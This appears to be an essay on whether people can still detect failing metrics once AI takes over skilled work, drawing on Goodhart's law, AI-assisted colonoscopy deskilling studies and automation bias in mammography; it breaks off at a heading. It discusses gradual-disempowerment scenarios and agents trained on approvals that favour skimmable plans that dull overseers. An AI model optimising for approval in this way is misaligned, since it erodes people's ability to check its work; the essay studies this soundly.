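# Whether people can still tell when a metric has failed after AI takes over the work

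## The argument and the four claims it depends on

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a good that is hard to measure. Police forces count reported crimes because nobody can count the crimes they prevented. Schools use examination marks in place of learning, and cancer-screening programmes use the growths their doctors find in place of the cancers they prevent. Large organisations could hardly run without such numbers. A proxy fails when it looks good, or improves, while the thing it stands for does not. Some researchers who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect these failures to become harder to notice as AI takes over skilled work, because people learn to notice them by doing the work themselves. The worry predates modern AI by decades. Past cases can help test it, since several professions have already handed tasks to machines or let a skill lapse.

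Reported crime is a proxy that can improve when the good it stands for, preventing crime, does not. Suppose a city promotes police commanders who bring down the number of reported burglaries. One commander puts more patrols on the streets. Another makes reporting slow and tedious, and has officers record break-ins as lost property. Both bring the figure down, and a mayor who sees only the figure cannot tell which of them prevented any burglaries. A detective who works in the second commander's district probably can, because she talks to shopkeepers who have given up calling the police. Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, contrasts reported crime with prevented crime in *What failure looks like* (2019), as an illustration that does not document any particular city.

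### Goodhart's law

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, he said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The commander who buries reports is an example of the adversarial mechanism, in which a person games the measure to serve his own goals. In the causal mechanism, a manager's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The regressional and extremal mechanisms can arise from selection alone, meaning picking whatever scores highest.

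In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so a high score usually reflects both quality and luck. Suppose a hospital group scores surgeons whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the score adds random error with the same standard deviation. When a surgeon scores above 100, on average half of the excess is luck. If the group hires the top scorer among 10 candidates, it can expect a score of about 122 and a true quality of about 111. If it searches among 1,000, it can expect a score of about 146 and a true quality of about 123. The wider search finds a better surgeon on average, but it also roughly doubles the expected gap between score and true quality, from 11 points to 23.

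In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal across the ordinary range but not beyond it. Ignoring random error, suppose that scores up to 130 are accurate, but that surgeons get past 130 only by turning away difficult patients, which puts their real worth 40 points below their score. When a surgeon's score rises from 128 to 135, her real worth falls from 128 to 95.

These forms differ in what it takes to notice them. Anyone who knows the size of the random error can shrink a score towards the average without knowing anything about surgery. No such formula helps above 130, because the data behind it come from the range where the score still worked. Somebody has to look at the patients, or wait and see how they fare. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage depends on how hard people optimise for the proxy, so they consider the problem especially pressing in AI. Christiano makes a similar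 point about machine learning, which lets people search a huge number of strategies for whichever one improves the metric.

### Tacit knowledge

Replacing a failed metric with a better one often works, but it is harder when the people who recognise quality cannot say how they do it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called this tacit knowledge, observing that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found the same problem among physicists trying to copy a new kind of laser. Published descriptions were not enough, and the laboratories that got a laser working had dealt with people who had already built one.

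In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described something close to this in industrial control rooms. Operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They then carried in their heads predictions and decisions about the plant, which a list of instrument readings does not contain. She held that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and that people taught it in a classroom, without practice, would probably not understand or remember much of it.

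A metric needs a rule, set in advance, for what to count. An example in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) shows why this is difficult. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts develops a feel for strategic omissions, such as a missing clause that the client will one day need. A checklist can catch omissions that some lawyer has already noticed and written down, but the next omission depends on the client, the other party and what might go wrong between them.

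Tacit knowledge explains why metrics leave things out, but it doesn't establish that only a practised human can see what they leave out. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, and machine learning can pick up patterns that no expert ever put into words. An AI system that had learned from thousands of lawyers' corrections might spot the missing clause too.

### The four premises

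The argument that AI will leave proxy failure uncorrected rests on four premises:

1. **Recognition.** Noticing proxy failure takes expert judgement, the ability to assess the good itself without relying on the proxy.
2. **Decay.** Once AI does the work, that judgement fades in people who had it and never forms in people who would have acquired it.
3. **Concealment.** The loss goes unnoticed, because the proxy still looks fine and the people who might have known better are the ones losing the ability.
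4. **Rebuilding.** When the failure does surface, nobody can restore the judgement in time.

If all four claims hold, work drifts toward whatever the numbers reward and nobody corrects it. If any one is false, the drift can be prevented or corrected. If the recognition claim is false, an auditor with good records will catch the failure even if the experts are out of practice. If people can foresee the loss of judgement, they can set aside time for practice. If they can rebuild that judgement in a few months, the drift lasts a few months. A reader who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the conclusion a 24 per cent chance.

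Decay also assumes that people who lose the ability to do a task lose the ability to judge it. Most evidence of fading skill concerns doing the task, and people can lose that ability while still judging the work well. A sixty-year-old football coach who used to play can no longer play at the level he coaches, but he may still be an excellent judge of players. A coach who never played would be a better test of whether judgment depends on having done the task.

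### Who made which step

The claim that skills decay comes from Bainbridge. She wrote about process plants and, to a lesser extent, flight decks, where designers automate what they can and leave a human to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. She also feared that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

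She also came close to the recognition claim. She asked how a human monitor could decide which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. That objection applies even to a monitor whose skills are fully practised. Her version of the concealment claim was more about the plant than the person. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend shows until the fault can no longer be controlled.

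Bainbridge's operators, however, had a temperature or a pressure to hold, and it is obvious when a plant goes out of control. Slow drift in a school or a police force sets off no alarm, so it is harder to catch than anything she described. But slow drift also removes the time pressure that her argument relied heavily on, and she concluded that people without that pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

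The argument's conclusion comes from Christiano. He argues that companies, investors, police and legislators will pursue measurable proxies with ever more powerful optimisation, and that over time the proxies will stop tracking what people wanted. He grants that people will recognise the problem and improve the proxies for a while. He thinks this period ends because the work of correcting the proxies outgrows human reasoning, and he does not say that anyone forgets how to do it. He also has his own reason for expecting concealment, which is that the appearance of prosperity is itself one of the easily measured goals. He adds that there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

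Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and that this pressure weakens as AI replaces people. An economy could then thrive by traditional metrics while its growth had less and less to do with human needs. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training in a task as soon as they expect a machine to do it, so human skill can start to decline before the machine does the task well. But lost skill is secondary to their argument, since a population of experts with no bargaining power would be just as disempowered. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. The four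 premises don't need that assumption, because a system that stopped improving tomorrow would go on displacing practice for as long as people used it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect Bainbridge's argument to Goodhart's. AI agents carry out tasks of many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Developers often treat these approvals as a sign of success and may train on them. An alert overseer withholds approval from a weak plan, while a tired one accepts it because it reads fluently. If training rewards approvals from both overseers equally, it favours confident plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less attentive. Approval is a proxy for well-scrutinised action, and pursuing it weakens the judgement people need to notice when the proxy fails. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop. Their position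 paper assembles the loop from other people's findings and does not measure it as a whole.

The World Economic Forum essay, whose views are its author's own, applies the idea of decay to regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The author points out that such a law can guarantee that a person has the power to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to do so.

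The claim about rebuilding has the least support in this literature. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, repeat a warning that the cost of reclaiming independent judgement could become prohibitive, but they present this only as a possibility. Bainbridge was concerned with an operator who has seconds or minutes to respond, so we can infer little from her work about a profession that has years.

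### The case against

People do notice bad metrics and replace them. Britain and the United States track crime with police figures and also with surveys that ask a sample of households which crimes they have suffered, reported or not. Comparing the two would expose a commander who hides burglaries. Computers made it easy to optimise anything that people could reduce to arithmetic, and people still cared about justice and friendship. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that Christiano's measurement scenario is likely enough to worry about, but concedes that none of the objections is decisive.

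Earlier tools also have a better record than the decay premise suggests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A third, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked general use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The paper also cites a contrary study, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

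None of this bears directly on a professional who hands over the core of her job. Pupils with calculators still had to work out which sum to do, and older people who use more technology may simply be healthier to begin with. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI could break the pattern because it takes over the composition of thought, whereas earlier tools took over storage and calculation. They class this as a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. The field evidence they found for fading skill consists of one contested study of doctors performing colonoscopies, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

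Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan. That seems right for agents, but it is less persuasive for an AI system that drafts a report and leaves the reader a week to check it.

Outcome checks are the most serious challenge to recognition. An outcome check compares the proxy with what later happened, such as whether the patients lived or the bridge stood. It depends far more on good records and patience than on expertise. It fails when the good leaves no record or the result arrives decades late. Someone must also still decide which outcomes to record. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the large systems they discuss have no external reference points to measure against. Other AI systems may also detect failures,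 as AI code reviewers already do, but then the question is whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

### Three kinds of loss

"Losing a skill" can mean three things, each needing a different remedy. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. The person needs practice, such as the short period of hands-on control in every shift or the simulator time that Bainbridge suggested. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. A refresher course is not enough. The trainee needs a full apprenticeship, with real cases and someone to correct mistakes, but the machine now handles those cases. Collective loss happens when no one in a profession can do the work any more. With no teachers left, people must reconstruct the skill from documents and surviving objects, or find another country or company that kept it.

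These losses also become visible at different speeds. In a profession where careers last 40 years and equal numbers enter and retire each year, three quarters of practitioners would still have the old training ten years after entrants stopped learning by doing, and half would after twenty. The experienced half could catch the others' errors, so the profession's results might hardly change. The shortage would appear when the last of the experienced practitioners retired. By then, never-skilling would have become collective loss, and the period when it was easier to repair would have passed.

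### What would count as evidence

A past proxy failure supports the recognition premise if practitioners noticed the problem while the numbers still looked good. It counts against the premise if auditors, statisticians or complaining customers noticed first. The record is biased, though, because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which are the ones the argument is about.

A test of decay would compare how the same people handle similar cases without the machine, before and after a period of working with it, ideally alongside a comparison group randomly assigned to work without it. It should test how well they judge other people's work as well as how well they do their own. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. A falling catch rate would be consistent with decay, but also with automation bias, the tendency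 to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop checking when the machine raises no alert. People can stop checking even when their skill is intact, so testing the same overseers without the machine would help separate the two explanations.

A direct, inexpensive test of concealment is to ask practitioners to predict how well they would do unaided, then measure how well they do. Large overestimates would support the premise. Early complaints from the workforce would count against it, and software developers already complain of feeling distant from code that they must review. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators, aware that they could lose their skills, would otherwise switch the process to manual. She attributed this to the importance of skill to the people who had it.

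Evidence on rebuilding a skill must include both how long people took to recover it and how long they could manage without it. A five-year recovery is harmless if the old stock lasts ten years. The kind of loss matters too, because a veteran's recovery of her skill within a month is not evidence that a profession could recover it after its last veteran has died.

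## Endoscopists who used AI to find polyps

The most direct evidence on whether skill fades when AI shares the work comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for small growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing the tube. Some polyps are adenomas. Most adenomas never cause trouble, but a few turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes the ones she finds.

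Clinics track an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, as a proxy for the cancers she prevents. A laboratory identifies the tissue she removes, so she cannot raise her ADR by removing harmless bumps. Two large studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, by Kaminski and colleagues in 2010 and Corley and colleagues in 2014, linked a higher ADR to a lower risk of interval cancer, a cancer that appears after a colonoscopy that found none and before the next one is due.

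Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the link holds because ADR measures how carefully and completely the doctor inspects the bowel. If they are right, finding a tiny adenoma matters mainly as a sign that the same doctor would have found a dangerous one.

Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera picture in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist still steers the camera, judges what is in the box and removes the polyp, so the software takes over only part of the search. It raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7 per cent of patients with the software and 36.7 per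 cent without it.

### The Polish study

In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres joined a trial in which polyp-detection software turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly three months before the software arrived with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after. The comparison left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

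The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it arrived, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. That is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

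Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the decline came from reliance on the software, because people who get used to a prompt become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without one. They point to an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022), in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the picture when the software was running. Forgetting seems a less likely explanation, since the doctors had decades of practice, lost a fifth of their detections in three months, and kept doing unassisted work throughout. Marcin Romańczyk, the study's second author, told Science in Poland that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. The team did not check whether the decline reversed.

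If the effect is real, it also undermines some of the evidence in favour of the software. On AI days in the same three months, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of patients. Someone comparing AI days with non-AI days would credit the software with nearly three percentage points, but the doctors did worse on both kinds of day than in the months before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials may have the same flaw, because the doctors in the comparison group also use the software on other patients. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used the software before.

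### What else changed that winter

The 25.3 per cent figure could also have a different explanation. Something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection on all days, with the software then adding its usual few percentage points on the days it was on. Telling these explanations apart would require centres that never received the software, observed over the same months, and the study had none.

A heavier workload is an obvious candidate for the other cause. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to bring in patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. Doctors may therefore have spent less time on each patient. Data on withdrawal time, the minutes spent inspecting the bowel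 on the way out, would help to settle this, but the researchers had no record of it.

The patients changed too. More of them were men, which should have raised the ADR, and Budzyń and colleagues cite this as a reason to take the fall seriously. But the patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and age matters more than sex. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it would miss a shift towards younger patients within either group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

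Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean. Like the top surgeons' scores in the previous section, an unusually high detection rate is probably partly luck and will tend to fall. The two centres that started highest fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent and from 29.4 to 21.0, while the two that started lowest fell only from 22.9 to 19.0 and from 21.7 to 20.9. The doctors' rates show the same pattern. Five women started at 37.5 per cent and 14 men at 25.2, and both groups ended at 22.4. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two thirds of the drop in detections.

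Regression to the mean explains why the best performers lost the most, but it explains the overall fall less well. The researchers did not pick these centres for their high detection rates, and if only luck were involved, the weaker centres should have risen a little. They fell slightly instead. The group as a whole would have to have been lucky in the autumn of 2021, which is possible with 795 patients but less likely.

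Advanced adenomas, which matter most, are large or have cell changes closer to cancer. They averaged 0.062 per procedure before the software and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These figures show no meaningful loss, but advanced adenomas are rare, and the interval for the difference in their average runs from -0.03 to 0.03, so a loss of nearly half is still possible.

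### The letters and the reply

The journal printed several letters in December 2025. One, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which lesions matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work when the software is missing or wrong. The steady figure for advanced adenomas fits their account, though the study did not measure where the doctors' attention went.

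Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, worry more about never-skilling, in which trainees may learn to wait for a box on the screen and so never learn to search for polyps themselves. They also point out that current devices do not alert a doctor who withdraws the camera too fast or leaves part of the bowel wall out of view.

Both letters recommend regular practice with the software switched off. However, the Polish centres were already alternating days with and without AI, and the decline appeared on the days without it, so the study gives no reason to think that time away from the software is enough by itself. Scheduled practice with a supervisor and feedback could work better than ordinary shifts without the software.

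In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They agree that evidence on less experienced doctors is scarce. They also write that detection fell once AI "was withdrawn", which is confusing because the centres kept using the software on other days. The difference became important when researchers in Norway did withdraw it.

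### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. After exclusions, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

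The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when a doctor finds adenomas more often than a set rate and falls when she finds them less often. If a doctor's skill declined, her line would bend downwards. Neither group of doctors showed a decline. For unassisted procedures, the line climbed faster over time among doctors whose adenoma detection rate had been 25 per cent or more before the software, and did not change significantly among those who had started below 25 per cent.

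*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (Sinonquel, 2025), an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also contrasts the result with a Polish decline that it mistakenly says occurred among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 Polish doctors were experienced.

How reassuring the signal is depends on how those doctors would have performed without AI. People often improve over three years, especially in a hospital that is studying them. That improvement could hide a modest harm from the software, and nobody can separate the two effects without a comparison group of doctors who hadn't used AI.

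In a supplementary table from the same study, Henry and East noticed that the doctors had found more of the dangerous lesions without the software. The figures for high-grade adenomas, those with the most abnormal cells, were 4.6 per cent without it and 3.0 per cent with it. For invasive cancers, they were 1.8 and 0.7 per cent. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors from serious polyps by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

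In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group gave the counts behind those percentages. The doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers without the software, and 72 high-grade adenomas and 16 cancers with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the counts are directly comparable, and the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears. The percentages for the unassisted group don't match the counts divided by 2,356 patients, but they would make sense as shares of all the lesions found. If so, finding extra tiny polyps with the software would lower the percentage of serious lesions even if doctors missed nothing.

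The difference in cancers remains, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 31 to 16 only a few times in a hundred. Okumura's group argue that the difference reflects some unmeasured difference between the patients, because the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and the software mainly helps with small, subtle lesions. That seems more plausible than a box on the screen causing doctors to overlook a 2-centimetre tumour. Still, the group concede that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI leads to fewer cancers later.

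### Taking the software away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: without AI, with it, then without it again. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

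The trial measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than ADR. Norway's endoscopy registry records this rate, which needs no laboratory result. With the software, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. The experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3 to 26.7 per cent, a change well within chance. The table compares the unassisted rates with the Polish ones.

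| Group | Unassisted, before AI | Unassisted, after exposure | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced, any adenoma, AI still in use on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced, any polyp of 5 mm or more, AI removed | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced, same measure, AI removed | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

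Neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly after the software was removed. Of the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. Of the inexperienced doctors, three got worse, two got better and two stayed about the same. The inexperienced group's raw rate rose by more than four points, but its odds ratio is close to 1. Its patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which both make polyps easier to find.

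Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary, lasting through exposure to the software and disappearing some time after it ends. This could reconcile their result with the Polish one, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian team tested them after it had gone. A temporary decline would fit reliance on the software better than decay of skill, and would be reassuring to anyone worried about rebuilding it.

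But nobody in Norway observed the decline that supposedly faded, because the doctors used the software throughout the middle phase and there are no unassisted results from that period. The experienced doctors, who are comparable to the Polish group, gained nothing from the software. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether some of them disliked it and used it little. If so, those doctors would have had no decline to recover from when it was removed.

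The Japanese results also count against the suggestion that exposure alone lowers unassisted detection. Okumura's doctors worked in rooms with and without the software for three years, so they too were exposed to it while researchers measured their work without it. Their unassisted detection did not decline, though ordinary improvement may have hidden an effect.

The Norwegian intervals are also compatible with a lasting loss. Their lower ends, applied to the starting rates, correspond to about 23 per cent for the experienced doctors and 27 per cent for the inexperienced, a fall of roughly five points in each case. The Polish central estimate of 0.69 lies outside both intervals, but the milder part of the Polish range, from 0.76 to 0.89, lies inside the interval for experienced doctors. There were also few data on the inexperienced doctors in the last phase, when three of the seven did 25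 procedures or fewer.

Counting only polyps of 5 millimetres or more could also hide an effect. The figure for advanced adenomas held steady, so the Polish doctors may have been missing mostly tiny ones, which that count would mostly leave out. A better test would follow doctors from the week they lose the software, record every adenoma, and include a comparison group that never had it. Budzyń and colleagues propose a randomised crossover trial, in which doctors switch between conditions in random order.

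### When the software finds the adenomas

Even before AI, ADR had a weakness, which is that it counts a patient once however many adenomas the doctor finds. Suppose two doctors each find adenomas in 30 of 100 patients. One stops after removing the first adenoma from each patient, while the other keeps looking and removes 75 in total. Both have an ADR of 30 per cent. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describe this as the "one-and-done" problem and discuss counting adenomas per colonoscopy as a second measure. In Poland, at least, doctors do not seem to have started stopping early, as patients with any adenoma had 1.91 on average before the software was introduced and 1.92 after.

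The adenoma detection rate (ADR) counts a 3-millimetre adenoma the same as a large one. That did little harm as long as doctors found both by the same careful looking. Software that highlights small adenomas on the screen can raise the rate without making anyone look more carefully, and it can't reveal adenomas in parts of the bowel the camera never showed. Henry and East warn that this could break the link between ADR and later cancers and leave the measure open to gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant's term for such a break is the causal mechanism.

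The trial data are mostly consistent with that worry. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy*, a meta-analysis of seven randomised trials of one widely used device, reports a 12 per cent relative increase in ADR. For advanced adenomas, which three of the trials reported, the increase was 1 per cent, with an interval from a 10 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise. Puig and Pellisé describe two trials in patients whose stool tests had shown blood, a group in which advanced growths are common. In both trials, the software helped doctors find more small lesions but no more advanced ones. However, the 44-trial meta-analysis that Zhou cites includes 22 studies that counted advanced growths and cancers together. Doctors found them in 12.7 per cent of patients with the software and 11.5 per cent without, a small gain that chance would not easily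 explain.

Finding more polyps has drawbacks. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that doctors using AI remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. Finding small adenomas also leads to repeat examinations, and Puig and Pellisé cite simulations in which these follow-ups increase substantially but the benefit in cancers prevented remains uncertain.

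Budzyń and colleagues measured deskilling by the decline in adenoma detection rate (ADR), and that decline can still matter even if small adenomas hardly do. Researchers established the link between ADR and cancer on doctors working without software, where the rate reflects how thoroughly they search. An unassisted ADR of 22 per cent can therefore still be a warning about thoroughness, even if an assisted ADR of 25 per cent no longer means what it used to. Their Polish study had too few advanced adenomas to show whether the warning was justified.

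Most of the largest studies still measure success by ADR. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports what happened when the US Veterans Health Administration gave computer-aided detection devices to randomly selected facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 269 endoscopists worked at 42 facilities with the device and 547 at 97 facilities without it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, ADR rose by 4 percentage points at the equipped sites and fell slightly at the others. This is strong evidence that the device raises ADR in ordinary practice, which earlier studies outside trials had mostly failed to show. It doesn't show how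 many of the extra adenomas would have become cancers.

One analysis of more than 3 million US colonoscopy records does look at cancers. It compared 2015–2019, before AI, with 2022–2025, when clinics were adopting it. Interval cancers were nearly half as common in the later period, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). This is the right kind of outcome check, but as HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* makes clear, it compares two periods. It therefore can't separate the effect of AI from other improvements between them, such as in equipment or training.

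### Who noticed

Specialists saw the problem with ADR early, mostly by thinking about their own work. Aniwan and colleagues were already testing supplementary measures in 2016. James East, who co-wrote the letter on the Japanese study, published an article with Jens Rittscher in 2020 about how the software's performance would interact with human nature, and he cites that article when discussing the risk of gaming. The larger of the two trials in patients with blood in their stool came out in 2023. Clinical judgement produced the suspicion and trial data then tested it, which modestly supports the recognition premise.

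The data needed some of that judgement as well. A statistician with no medical training could see that ADR went up and advanced adenomas did not, but only because pathologists had already worked out which adenomas were dangerous and the trial's designers had counted them separately. Once those categories exist, anyone can use them, even if endoscopists lose practice. The Japanese exchange is a caution here too, because it took specialists to look in a supplementary table, but it took arithmetic to see that part of the difference they found there was probably an effect of the denominator.

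So far, professionals are questioning ADR as a proxy while its numbers look good. In 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made only a weak recommendation for the software, citing its uncertain effect on cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation, for much the same reason. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a device for three months, found an ADR of 40.1 per cent with it and 41.8 per cent without, and stopped using it.

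The Polish study does not show whether the doctors noticed their own skills declining, because the researchers did not ask them. They collected the data from examination records, starting in April 2022, and published in August 2025. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians worried about losing skills, but a doctor can worry about deskilling in general without noticing a missed adenoma.

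Whether a clinic would notice a decline in unassisted skill depends on how it records its detection rates. In Poland the combined rate for assisted and unassisted procedures fell to 24.0 per cent, so even a centre that never recorded the two separately could have seen that something was wrong. Where the software raises the overall rate by four points, as at the Veterans Health Administration, a decline in unassisted skill could go unnoticed. A clinic that uses the software on every patient has no unassisted rate.

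Some doctors doubt that this matters. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that medicine has let many old skills go without harm. But Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote the editorial published alongside the Polish study, argues that AI needs people to supervise it for as long as it is in use. Developers train an algorithm on the patients and equipment of a particular time, and its performance can worsen as those change. Records of interval cancers would eventually reveal a bad algorithm, but Okumura's group expect this to take much longer follow-up and far more patients than they had. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. That could show a problem within months, if hospitals keep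 doing some colonoscopies without AI.

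## Mammogram readers given wrong advice by AI

The colonoscopy studies examined how sharing work with software affects a doctor's skill. They could not confirm or refute the recognition premise, which is that this skill helps doctors notice when the software is wrong. Breast screening allows a more direct test, because researchers can give radiologists wrong advice about images whose correct reading the researchers already know.

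Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS that runs from normal to highly suspicious. The grade largely decides whether a woman comes back for more tests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

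| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the advice was right | Graded correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still graded over half of the images incorrectly. Experience helps people catch a machine's errors, but a clinic that relied on its most experienced readers would still miss many of them.

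The experiment probably exaggerates how often this happens in practice, since a hospital would soon stop using a system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Every image also came with an AI suggestion, so nobody knows how the same readers would have graded those 12 images without one.

The table also shows how easily a clinic could overlook the value of experience. Suppose a real system gave wrong advice on 5 per cent of images and readers behaved as they did here. Inexperienced readers would grade 76.7 per cent of all images correctly and very experienced readers 80.5 per cent, a gap of under four points, even though the gap on the images with wrong advice would be 26 points.

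### False alarms

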